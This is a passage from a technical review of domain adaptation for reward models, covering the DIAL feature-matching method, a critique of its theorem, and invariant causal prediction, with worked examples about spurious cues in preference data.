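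In the third task, the domains do not differ. The source is ten labeled comparisons from CValues, a safety dataset, and the target is the rest of that dataset, with 130,000 unlabeled examples for training. Unlabeled data probably help here because the good and bad answers form fairly distinct groups, so a few labels are enough to identify which group is which. The benefit depended on which ten examples were labeled. With two of the three samples, accuracy rose by about 10 and 9 points. With the third, it rose from 0.820 to 0.852, a gain smaller than the standard error of 0.042.

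The essay task is the only one that changes what people are judging, from fragments of 10 to 100 words to whole essays of 200 to 600. DIAL and both text-prediction baselines improved on the ordinary reward model, with correlations of 0.556 for DIAL and 0.562 and 0.558 for the baselines. DIAL had a slightly higher Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, at 0.577 against 0.567 for both baselines. The differences between DIAL and the baselines are no larger than the variation between seeds.

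DIAL thus closed the entire gap between source labels and target labels in the language task, more than half of it in the rewriting task, and about 14% in the essay task. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but matching plausibly helps most when the domains differ in form and least when they differ in what makes an answer good.

### Other ways to use unlabeled answers

All of these results come from one team and one model of about two billion parameters. Several later papers address the same gap with other methods. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, also assumed labeled source data and unlabeled target data, but they used language models of seven and eight billion parameters and did not test feature matching. Their most effective method was pseudo-labeling, in which a larger model writes an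 answer to each target prompt, and training treats that answer as better than the one already in the dataset.

One task was to adapt a model from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. A judge model preferred Llama 3.1 8B's news summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time after Llama was trained to imitate the Reddit summaries, and 83% of the time after it was trained to imitate the larger model's answers. But this second method, pseudo-labeling, also made a model's answers to the same prompt much more alike, and it transfers the larger model's preferences, which may include biases that the developer hoped to remove.

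*GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from 100,000 unlabeled pairs of answers before fine-tuning on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries. It scored 67.4 on summaries when the unlabeled pairs included no summaries, 71.6 when they were a general mixture, and 74.7 when they were all summaries. Unlabeled data from the right domain helped, but the method still needs some labels from that domain. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable for low-resource Indian languages, and proposes putting a few relevant examples in the prompt.

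Researchers still discuss feature matching, though. *SDiaReward* (2026) presents a reward model for spoken dialogue that scores scripted replies lower than spontaneous ones, even when the scripted reply is the correct choice. The paper suggests domain-invariant alignment as future work.

### Adapting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can itself create a new domain, because the language model's answers gradually become less like the ones people compared. Collecting new comparisons at every stage would be expensive, so Wu and Choudhury treat the original comparisons as the source and the language model's latest answers as the target. After each pass of reinforcement learning, they sample one answer per prompt and use DIAL to adapt the reward model before the next pass.

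One experiment used XSTest, a set of questions for testing whether a model refuses the right requests. Some only sound dangerous, such as "How do I *kill* a Python process". A larger language model classified each answer, and the true reward was based on whether the model being trained had complied or refused as it should. With DIAL, that model improved faster over 20 passes and did better on held-out questions. However, the training set had only 227 prompts, and the comparison was uneven because the reward model kept training on the original preference data in the DIAL runs but stayed fixed in the ordinary runs. A third set of runs, with the extra preference training but no critic, would have separated the effect of matching from that of more training.

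Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address the same problem without matching features. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but weight each one by how much more likely the current language model is to write those two answers than the original model was. With a one-billion-parameter model on a summarization task, their method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Part of the gain came from a change to the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. Their method moves that point forward at each stage. In a separate single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

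### The odd-one-out test

Wu and Choudhury ran one experiment in which a spurious cue works in the source domain and fails in the target domain. They used chatbots to list 100 each of desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. Each question shows five foods, four from one category and one from another, and asks which does not fit. The reward model scores each of the five as an answer, and gets the question right if it scores the odd one highest. A random guess is right 20% of the time.

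Suppose each source question lists four desserts and one other item, as in "Cake, Pie, Ice Cream, Apple, Cookies", where the correct answer is the apple. A reward model could learn to pick the item unlike the others, or to pick whatever is not a dessert. Both rules are right on every source question, so the source labels provide no basis for choosing between them. But if each target question lists four fruits and one other item, the second rule no longer works. It scores all five items equally when the odd one is a sauce, a vegetable or a snack, and it ranks the odd one last when the odd one is a dessert. If the odd items come equally often from these four categories and ties are broken at random, the rule is right 15% of the time.

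Unlabeled target questions can help because they show how often each property occurs in the target domain. In both domains, one item in five is the odd one out. One item in five is also not a dessert in the source, but in the target this is true of 95% of items (all the fruits and three quarters of the odd items). If the language model's features represent whether something is a dessert, the critic can use them to tell the domains apart, so training pushes the language model to suppress them. Features for being the odd one out don't help the critic, so matching doesn't suppress them, and they still identify the right answer in the source, as the preference loss requires.

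Wu and Choudhury tried all 20 combinations of source and target category, with three seeds each. The ordinary reward model averaged 31.8% accuracy on the target questions, while DIAL averaged 55.9% and did better in every combination. The largest gain was with snacks as the source and sauces as the target, where accuracy rose from 24.8% to 68.3%. The smallest was with vegetables as the source and fruits as the target, where it rose from 70.8% to 75.6%.

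The ordinary model's average is about twice what a rule like "not a dessert" would achieve alone, so the model must usually have learned something more useful as well. DIAL still got 44% of the questions wrong. One possible reason is that a model needs to recognize categories to see which item is out of place, and matching may suppress some of that information along with the spurious cue. Wu and Choudhury also acknowledge that for some choices of categories, the model could keep a spurious rule even if matching succeeds.

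Even so, this is the best evidence that marginal matching can remove a spurious cue without anyone naming it. It worked because the cue became far more common in the target while the true cause stayed equally common. Reinforcement learning does not reliably meet this condition. If a language model learns to add thank-you notes, they become more common than in the original comparisons, and matching would suppress that feature. But matching would also suppress accuracy if the model learned to be more accurate. In the edit-note example, neither feature changes in frequency, so a critic given only the note could not distinguish forum A from forum C.

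## Why matched features can still be spurious

Whether it matters that matching leaves the edit note in place depends on why matching was supposed to find the causes of preferences to begin with. Wu and Choudhury make the case partly with a theorem and partly in words, and it comes down to five steps:

1. One preference function holds in both domains.
2. The reward model is smooth, so similar answers get similar scores.
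3. Its error in the target is therefore at most its error in the source plus a multiple of the distance between the domains.
4. Training that brings the two domains' features closer together therefore lowers the error in the target.
5. The features that survive are the ones people care about in both domains, so they are the causes of the preferences.

The same preference function plausibly holds for a question and its Korean translation. Smoothness is also easy to accept, since Shen and colleagues point out that the usual components of neural networks have bounded slopes. The problem is the conclusion drawn from these assumptions.

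### The theorem and its proof

Let f(x, y) be the true preference function, which gives every answer the score it deserves. Wu and Choudhury define the error of a reward model r in a domain as the average of

σ( r(x, y_loss) − r(x, y_win) ),

where f decides which answer wins. This is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the wrong choice, so a model that puts every winner 2.20 points ahead has an error of 10%. Their Theorem 1 concerns a reward model whose score never changes by more than K times the distance between two texts. It states that

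error in target ≤ error in source + (K/2) × W₁(μ_S, μ_T),

where μ_S and μ_T are the distributions of prompts and answers in the two domains and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between them.

The proof starts from the fact that σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) changes only slightly when the texts change slightly. It then replaces the average over pairs with an average over single answers y, each compared with other answers y′ from the same domain. This step has two faults. First, f had fixed which answer was the winner, but y and y′ are not labeled as winner and loser. If both come from the same pool, the average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) is ½ for every reward model, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. Second, the average over y′ depends on which answers the domain contains, so it is a different function of y in each domain, but the proof uses the same function for both.

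The inequality can fail. Suppose every question has a long answer and a short one. In the source domain, the long answer is right and people prefer it. In the target domain, one digit of the long answer is different, which makes it wrong, and people prefer the short one. The same f can rank both pairs correctly, and the two domains are very close by any measure that treats one digit as a small change. A smooth reward model that scores long answers 2.20 points higher has an error of 10% in the source and about 90% in the target, where the theorem's bound is barely more than 10%. Wu and Choudhury require the reward model to be smooth but place no such condition on people's preferences, which can reverse when one digit changes or a "not" is added.

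Even a correct version of the theorem would not directly justify the training method. The theorem uses the distance between two collections of prompts and answers, which the datasets fix before training starts. Training instead reduces the distance between the language model's embeddings (its internal features) of those two collections. Some of this reduction can leave the reward scores unchanged, because if every embedding becomes half as long, the reward head can double its weights to compensate.

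Restating the theorem for embeddings instead of texts would require a single preference function for embeddings, meaning that two answers with the same embedding deserve the same score whichever domain they come from. Nothing guarantees this, even if one preference function holds for the texts, because training determines which answers share an embedding.

### The missing term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound on which much of this work builds. Let h be any classifier in a given set, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates in the source and the target. Leaving aside a correction for limited data,

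ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

D is the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers in the set, between how often the two disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. Unlabeled data are enough to estimate it. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any single classifier h* in the set can achieve.

In the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D higher in the target than in the source. In the source, h and h* disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

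If λ is large, no classifier in the set does well in both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that no one can expect to find a good one by training on the source alone. Shen and colleagues, whose Wasserstein method DIAL adapts, keep λ in their version of the bound, even though they assume that both domains share one labeling function. DIAL's theorem has the same form but omits λ. In the example with the changed digit, λ accounts for the failure, because any smooth reward model gives the right and wrong versions of the long answer nearly the same score, so its errors in the two domains add up to about 1.

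Measuring λ requires target labels, which the developer lacks. λ also doesn't stay fixed during training. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that λ can only stay the same or grow when a classifier works from features instead of the full input, because features never contain more information than the input. D can only stay the same or shrink. Training with matching therefore reduces the two measurable terms but may increase λ.

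### How the edit note survives

Suppose a developer has votes from forum A but only unlabeled answers from forum C. A deterministic feature sorts the four combinations of X1 (accuracy) and X2 (the note) into groups, with one value per group. The two combinations in which accuracy and the note agree are each 20 percentage points more common in A than in C, and the other two are each 20 points more common in C. A group is therefore equally likely in both forums only if it contains equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing combinations.

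There are 15 ways to divide four combinations into groups, and only three meet this condition for every group. One puts all four together, which makes the feature a constant. The other two split them into pairs, so the feature is either X1 alone or X2 alone. The table also includes the case where the features keep both X1 and X2, which exact matching rules out. Each row uses the rule that best fits the votes in A.

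| Features keep | Error in A | D | Error in A + D | λ | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and note | 10% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Note only | 10% | 0% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A method that minimizes the error in A plus the distance keeps the note and discards accuracy. Its predicted error in C would be 10%, but its actual error would be 90%. A model trained the ordinary way also errs on 90% of pairs in C, but it puts some weight on accuracy, which makes it less confident when it is wrong. Using the note alone raises the average loss in C from 1.70 to 2.08. If the weight on matching is as small as DIAL's 0.01, the network may well keep both features, but its predictions will still follow the note.

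The λ column shows what went wrong. With accuracy alone, one rule has an error of 25% in each forum, so λ is 50%. With the note alone, any rule that does well in A does badly in C, and the two errors add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with the average difference between the two domains' labeling functions, and here their bound is exact. If the first answer carries the note, it wins 90% of the time in A and 10% in C, a difference of 80 points. Adding this to the 10% error in A gives 90%, the actual error in C. For accuracy, the difference is zero and the bound is 25%.

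This example matches pairs of answers, whereas DIAL matches single answers, but the result is the same if each pair contains one accurate and one inaccurate answer. In that case, 35% of single answers in A are accurate and carry the note, compared with 15% in C. These probabilities, and those of the other combinations, are the same as they were for pairs.

Forums A and C do not share a preference function. When the first answer is more accurate and the second has the note, the first wins 25% of the time in A and 96% in C. A defender of matching could object to this difference, but it is absent from an example by Johansson and colleagues. Their data are points in a square, and in both domains a point has label 1 if it lies in the upper half and 0 otherwise. The source points fill the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target points fill the other two.

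In the source domain, a point's horizontal and vertical positions each predict its label perfectly. Each coordinate on its own also has the same distribution in both domains, so a model can keep either one with no source error and no distance between domains. A model that keeps the vertical coordinate labels every target point correctly, while one that keeps the horizontal coordinate gets them all wrong. Johansson and colleagues note that nothing in the observed data distinguishes the best outcome from the worst. In the edit-note example, the data instead favor the wrong feature.

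They also derive a bound on target error that combines a weighted source error, a penalty for target features that are rare in the source, and a term for information that the features have lost and that mattered more in the target. A developer can estimate the first two terms from source labels and unlabeled target data, but not the third. In the square example, the first two are zero and the information loss is 1, its maximum.

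Trained networks can fail in a similar way, matching distributions and predicting source labels accurately while missing the stable feature. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) reports an experiment on data with two features. One had a simple linear relation to the label, with noise added to none of the examples in one source domain, 10% in the other, and all of them in the target. The other, the stable feature, had a more complicated relation to the label that was the same in every domain. Adversarial matching and matching by maximum mean discrepancy reached at least 94% accuracy in both source domains, but only 53.0% and 62.9% in the target, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. A method that used information about which examples shared the same value of the stable feature reached 77.8%. The target figures varied by several points between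 runs. The experiment is not a direct test of DIAL, because the methods matched two labeled domains to each other without using target data.

Mahajan and colleagues also prove more generally that different choices of causal features can fit the data equally well, even with labels from several domains and knowledge of which examples come from the same underlying object. Concluding that a feature causes the preference because it remains after matching therefore requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

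### How accuracy can be lost

Suppose that 70% of source answers are accurate but only 30% of target answers are. A feature that correctly marks accurate answers in both domains then also helps predict the domain. A domain classifier that guesses "source" for accurate answers and "target" for inaccurate ones would be right 70% of the time. Exact matching has to remove this feature, even though people care about accuracy.

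Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on what any method can achieve in such a case. Let Y be the label, here whether an answer is accurate, and let Z be the features. If the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ × [ d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T) ]².

Here d is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square is the mean of the two distributions' divergences from their average, measured in bits. For shares of 70% and 30%, the average is 50%, each divergence is 0.119, and the distance is 0.345. If the features match perfectly, the errors in the two domains must then add up to at least 0.059.

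Counting errors directly gives a much stronger limit here. If the features match, any rule based on them labels the same share p of answers as accurate in both domains. The rule is wrong on at least |0.7 − p| of source answers and at least |p − 0.3| of target answers, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4. If accuracy is the only property the network can represent, the features can match only if they are constant, and the error rates then add up to 1.

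*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates Zhao and colleagues' result in strong terms, saying that when label shares differ between domains, better alignment increases joint error and methods that combine invariant features with low source error are "fundamentally flawed".

This conclusion needs qualification for preference data. If the two answers appear in random order, the first one wins half the time in every domain. But DIAL's critic takes single answers as input, and the share of good answers can differ considerably between domains. This is especially likely when the target answers come from a language model in the middle of reinforcement learning, since training is meant to improve them.

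The theorem does not rule out success for a reward model, which has to rank answers rather than classify them. The model could spread the accurate source answers over the top 70% of its scale and the accurate target answers over the top 30%. The scores would then have the same distribution in both domains, and every accurate answer would still outrank every inaccurate one from its own domain. But without target labels, training does not favor this arrangement over a wrong one.

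Equal shares do not guarantee success either, as another example from Zhao and colleagues shows. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. A rule that assigns label 1 to inputs between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere in both domains. If the network shifts the source up by 1 and the target down by 1, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so they match perfectly. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any rule is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one of the two domains, which means matching has raised λ from 0 to 1.

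Experiments on handwritten and printed digits show both the benefit and the harm of matching. In a popular benchmark, a network trains on plain handwritten digits and must then recognize digits laid over photographs. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier work achieved over 55% accuracy with source labels alone, over 80% after adding unlabeled target images, and over 95% with target labels. Matching helps there, and the ten digits are about equally common in both domains.

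They then changed the shares by removing some digits from the target. When source and target both contained plain handwritten digits, training on the source alone should have worked well, but adversarial matching did steadily worse as more digits were removed. With the photographic backgrounds, matching helped at first but eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

Surprisingly, the matched features still contained most of the information needed to distinguish the digits. When Johansson and colleagues kept those features and fitted a new classifier to them with target labels, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. The classifier trained on the source had misclassified digits that the features could still distinguish.

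Zhao and colleagues observed a related pattern when they adapted models between three digit datasets with different shares of each digit. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits their theorem, though other kinds of overtraining could produce a similar curve. A developer without target labels couldn't see when target accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

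### What matching removes

Wu and Choudhury warn that feature matching could fail in their own odd-one-out task. If every source question lists four fruits and one vegetable, and every target question lists four vegetables and one fruit, the network could align the embeddings of fruits and vegetables while learning the spurious rule "not fruit". In the target, that rule would give the lowest score to the fruit, which is the right answer.

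Whether this can happen depends on how often the feature occurs in each domain. If the critic receives all five items as answers, vegetables make up 20% of the source and 80% of the target, so a feature for "not fruit" reveals the domain. If each comparison contains only the odd item and one of the others, half of the answers are fruits in both domains, and the critic can't use "not fruit" to tell them apart, just as it can't use the edit note. Even with all five items, a perfect match requires only that some fifth of the target answers take the place of the source vegetables. That fifth could be the fruit in each question or the first vegetable on each list.

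All these cases fit into one table:

| | Equally common in both domains | More common in one domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal feature** | Can stay: accuracy in forums A and C | Has to go: accuracy at 70% and 30% |
| **Spurious cue** | Can stay: the edit note | Has to go: "not a dessert" in the odd-one-out test |

Only a feature's column affects whether matching removes it. The critic receives no preference labels, so it cannot distinguish causes from cues, and matching removes any feature that reveals the domain. Among the features in the first column, the model learns to use whichever best predict the source labels.

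### Three replies

Wu and Choudhury propose more diverse target data, so that the network has to represent "odd one out" instead of particular categories. This should help with food, because varied questions change how common each category is. It would not expose the edit note as spurious if every new forum also had exactly one note per pair. A forum where hardly anyone edits answers would, provided that accurate answers were as common there as in A. Diversity therefore helps when it changes how common the spurious cues are without changing how common the causal features are, which is hard to check for a developer who doesn't know which features are causal.

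A second reply is to match the feature distributions less strictly. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, agree that ordinary matching can increase the third term of the bound without limit, and propose a relaxed form that overcomes some of the strict version's problems. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalizing target features only where they are rare in the source. With accuracy at 70% and 30%, both kinds of answer are common in the source, so the model could keep the feature.

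Relaxing the matching test addresses the loss of accuracy but does not rule out the edit note, since any feature that passes the strict test also passes a looser one. It can even let back in cues that strict matching would have removed. In the odd-one-out test, for example, 20% of source answers are not desserts. If 20% is common enough to count as covered, the model can keep the rule "not a dessert".

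The third reply is to weight the source examples so that they resemble the target before matching or training. If accurate source answers count 0.43 times and inaccurate ones 2.33 times, their shares change from 70% and 30% to the target's 30% and 70%, and matching no longer requires discarding accuracy. Weighting gives correct results if the source covers everything in the target and the label depends on the input in the same way in both.

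In the edit-note example, the second condition fails, and weighting makes matters worse. To make A resemble C, the developer would give a weight of 0.43 to pairs where accuracy and the note agree and 2.33 to pairs where they disagree. In the weighted votes, the error rate is 19% for the note and 54% for accuracy, which makes accuracy look worse than a coin toss. The true error rates in C are 90% for the note and 25% for accuracy.

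Yet the same weights would be exactly right for a forum C′ whose answers have the same mix of accuracy and notes as those in C, but where votes depend on the two features as they do in A. Predicting votes from the note really would give errors on 19% of pairs there, and predicting them from accuracy would give errors on 54%. The unlabeled data from C and C′ are identical, so a method that has only these data and the votes from A must give the same predictions in both. Whatever rule the method produces, its error rates in the two forums add up to at least 79%.

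In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved more generally that two tasks can look identical in their training data even though weighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. They also showed that similar unlabeled distributions are not enough for success, even when each input has the same label distribution in both domains. There must also be a single classifier that does well in both domains.

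More unlabeled answers from C would not resolve the ambiguity. Votes from forum B would at least give a warning, because the note matches the vote less often in B than in A, while accuracy matches it equally often in both.

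## Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this kind of comparison between labeled domains into a statistical test for causes. The method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), takes labeled data from several domains and a list of measured variables, and returns those it can identify as direct causes of the label. Given votes from forums A and B, it correctly rejects the note but doesn't return accuracy. The reason it misses accuracy applies to any preference data in which the two answers appear in random order.

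### The assumption and the test

Suppose the label Y depends on its direct causes and some random noise, and the domains differ because something has changed the other variables. Accurate answers may be more common in one forum, or writers may add more notes in another. Statisticians call such a change an intervention, even if nobody made it deliberately. If no intervention changes how Y responds to its causes, the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes is the same in every domain. The distribution of Y given one of its effects can differ between domains, because an intervention can change how the effect depends on Y. That is why the note's agreement with the vote differs between forums.

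ICP works backward from this fact. For a set S of variables with values X_S, the hypothesis is that

P(Y | X_S = x) is the same in every domain, for every value x.

Peters and colleagues mostly use a linear version, in which Y is a weighted sum of the variables in S plus noise, and neither the weights nor the distribution of the noise changes between domains. The procedure has three steps:

1. Test the hypothesis for every set S at a significance level α, such as 5%. This includes the empty set, for which the hypothesis is simply that Y has the same distribution everywhere.
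2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Return the variables that all of these sets have in common.

### The guarantee

Let S* be the set of direct causes. Its hypothesis is true, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever S* survives, it is one of the sets that step 3 intersects, and the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. Therefore

P(every returned variable is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α.

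The number of other sets ICP tests doesn't matter, because wrongly accepting one can only shrink the intersection, and wrongly rejecting one still leaves S* among the sets being intersected.

But the guarantee only limits false discoveries, so the method satisfies it even when it returns no variables. With a single domain it always returns none, because nothing can vary between domains. Adding domains can only increase the number of causes that the data identify. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that separate interventions on every variable other than Y are enough to identify all the direct causes of Y, if each intervention changes its variable's mean or variance. Interventions on effects of Y only rule out those effects.

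One test of ICP used activity levels for 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. ICP predicted eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked against deletions it had not used, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and two other causal methods each got two of their top eight right. In simulations, ICP's rate of false discoveries stayed at or below the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings.

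### The edit-note example

With unlimited votes from A and B, the four possible sets give these results:

| Variables in the set | Pairs considered | First answer wins in A | First answer wins in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% | 50% | Passes |
| Accuracy | First is more accurate | 75% | 75% | Passes |
| Note | First has the note | 90% | 80% | Fails |
| Accuracy and note | First is more accurate and has the note | 96% | 92% | Fails |

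The two sets that pass are the empty set and accuracy alone. They have no variable in common, so ICP returns nothing.

Part of the problem is that A and B differ only in how writers use notes, which is an effect of the vote. But more varied forums would not help, because of the random order. Take any two answers, and let q be the probability that people prefer a particular one of them. If a coin toss decides which answer to list first, the first one wins with probability

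½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

This holds for every pair, so Y has the same distribution in every domain. The empty set therefore fails the test only by chance, with probability at most α. Whenever the empty set passes, the intersection is empty, no matter how many forums, votes and features the data contain.

Always listing the winner first doesn't help, because Y is then +1 in every domain and the empty set still passes the test. A voter habit of favoring the first answer doesn't help either. If the habit is equally strong in every domain, the empty set still passes. If its strength varies, the voting process differs between domains, so accuracy fails the test along with the empty set.

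### Ways to get an answer

One solution is to collect ratings of single answers. Suppose people rate answers as good or bad, their ratings agree with accuracy 75% of the time in both A and B, and 70% of answers are accurate in A but only 30% in B. Then 60% of answers in A get a good rating, compared with 40% in B, so the empty set fails but accuracy still passes. If the note matches the rating in 90% of cases in A and 80% in B, every set that contains it fails, so ICP returns accuracy. Exact feature matching had to discard accuracy at the same 70% and 30% shares, but ICP benefits from this difference because changing the share of accurate answers amounts to an intervention on the cause.

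Peters and colleagues applied ICP to real data with a yes-or-no label, whether American pupils went on to earn a bachelor's degree. They treated pupils who lived near a four-year college and those who lived farther away as two domains. The share with degrees differed enough between the two for the empty set to fail. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of the 13 attributes, 1,565 passed, and ICP identified test scores and having a father without a college degree as causes. Nobody knows the true causes, so the example shows only that the method can give an answer.

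Ratings preserve the guarantee but make its assumption harder to satisfy. If one pool of raters is more lenient than another, accuracy also fails the test. In a comparison, leniency applies to both answers and cancels out. A developer could instead keep the comparisons and order the answers by a rule fixed in advance, such as putting the newer language model's answer first. If the newer model is more accurate in 80% of pairs in one forum and 60% in another, its answer wins 65% and 55% of the time, so the empty set fails the test. This approach requires the choice of model to affect votes only through features the developer has measured.

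*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) instead changes the last step of the procedure, choosing the accepted set that predicts best. With votes from forums A and B, that set contains only accuracy, which predicts votes equally well in forum C.

The rule lacks ICP's guarantee against false discoveries. If the note had agreed with the vote in 90% of pairs in both A and B, all four sets would have passed. The rule would then have kept the note and erred on 90% of pairs in C, while ICP would have returned no variables. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues accept this risk because their aim is prediction, and they say ICP "performs very badly" at it. For instance, ICP uses no variables when all the domains are identical.

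Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer a different, worst-case guarantee. It covers every target domain in which Y has the same distribution given the chosen set of variables as in the training domains. Across these domains, the best predictor based on that set has the smallest possible worst-case squared error, because in some of them the other variables carry no further information and relying on them cannot help. Without target labels, a developer can't check that the real target is one of these domains. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful claim about an unseen domain is possible without an assumption of this kind.

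An intersection can also be empty because two variables are nearly interchangeable. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) looked for causes of national fertility rates, with continents as the domains. Three sets of variables passed the invariance test. One contained only under-five mortality, and the other two included infant mortality, which is highly correlated with it. The intersection was empty, but every accepted set contained one of these two variables, so at least one of them could still be identified as a cause. The same inference fails for randomly ordered comparisons, because the empty set is also accepted there.

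### Unmeasured variables

ICP needs a list of variables, but a reward model's input is text. A developer could have a language model label each answer for accuracy, tone and other features, but labeling errors can break the invariance. In the ratings example, suppose the accuracy labels are right 90% of the time. Answers labeled accurate would get a good rating 73% of the time in A and 65% in B, because more of the "accurate" labels are wrong in B. With enough data, accuracy would fail the test, and ICP would return nothing. Invariant risk minimization, an extension of ICP, is meant to learn suitable features from the raw input instead.

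Unmeasured causes can have the same effect. Suppose the medical experts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, who prefer jargon, are more common in one domain, and nobody records who they are. Responses with jargon will then be chosen more often in that domain, even though no individual's taste has changed.

Defenders of ICP usually argue that it tends to give no answer in such cases, which is better than a wrong one. Peters and colleagues explain that if the hypothesis fails for the true causes, it will often fail for every other set too. Some wrong set may still pass, but under certain assumptions the output will, with high probability, contain only direct or indirect causes of the label and none of its effects, which would still exclude the edit note.

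Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, allow for hidden common causes and use unlabeled data from the target. Their method identifies which variables are statistically independent of each other, works out which causal structures could explain the pattern, and avoids features whose relation to the label might change in the target. They have to assume that the change of domain does not affect the label directly, which they call a strong assumption, but they consider something like it necessary.

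### Testing the sets

The guarantee also requires a valid test. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct a nonlinear case in which a linear test with unlimited data accepts only one set of features, which includes an effect of the label. Their nonlinear version of ICP tests whether the label is independent of the domain given X_S. No useful test of this kind is valid for every possible distribution, so they compared several in simulations. One fairly robust test fits a single flexible model to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same distribution in every domain. All the tests had trouble detecting the label's causes when there were more than two. This is discouraging for preferences, since people probably judge answers on many features.

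Even in linear models, comparing regression slopes isn't enough. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same structure as the edit-note example, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. X2 is ½Y plus noise in the first domain and 2Y plus noise in the second. A regression of Y on X2 happens to have a slope of 0.4 in both, so a test of slopes alone would accept X2. ICP rejects X2 because it also compares the variance of the errors, which is 0.8 in the first domain and 0.2 in the second.

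The number of sets is also an obstacle, since p variables have 2^p subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues first selected ten candidate causes for each gene and then tested only sets of up to three, which left 176 sets per gene. Selecting candidates first weakens the guarantee, because it may discard a true cause.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a non-empty invariant set with some predictive value exists is NP-hard, even for linear models, two domains and unlimited data. They convert a logical formula into two domains that have such a set exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding invariant sets would therefore also determine whether the formula can be satisfied, a problem with no known fast algorithm.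 The difficulty remains even when the data determine the best invariant set.

This is a worst-case result, and particular datasets may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a faster method that adds a penalty to ordinary pooled regression. The penalty on each variable is larger if including it could make the best predictions differ more between domains. As the penalty grows, the result moves toward the causal solution, and under additional conditions it reaches that solution with a manageable amount of computation.

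### When the labeling rule changes

ICP assumes that no intervention affects the label. Preference data can violate this assumption because tastes differ between pools of annotators. For example, if Reddit readers and paid annotators value jokes differently, no feature set that includes jokes would pass a test of invariance across the two groups' votes. One precaution is to draw all annotators from the same pool and form domains by varying the prompts or the models that write the answers.

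Peters and colleagues also suggest a weaker test for cases where the labeling rule has changed in only a few domains. It accepts a set of features that is invariant in all but a chosen number of domains. But with two labeled domains, leaving one out makes every set pass.

More recent methods try to infer the new labeling rule from unlabeled data. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) does this for linear models. It requires the label to have at least one measured effect, because otherwise the unlabeled data would contain no evidence of the change in the rule. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, November 2026) extends the idea to labels with a fixed number of categories.

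Imagine a forum D whose writers add notes as in forum A, so that the note agrees with the vote 90% of the time, but whose readers may have different tastes. There are no votes from D. Among pairs where the first answer is more accurate, the first answer has the note in 34%. If p is the share of these pairs in which the first answer won, then

0.34 = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 0.3. Readers in D therefore prefer the less accurate answer 70% of the time. The note, which ICP rejects, is what makes this calculation possible.

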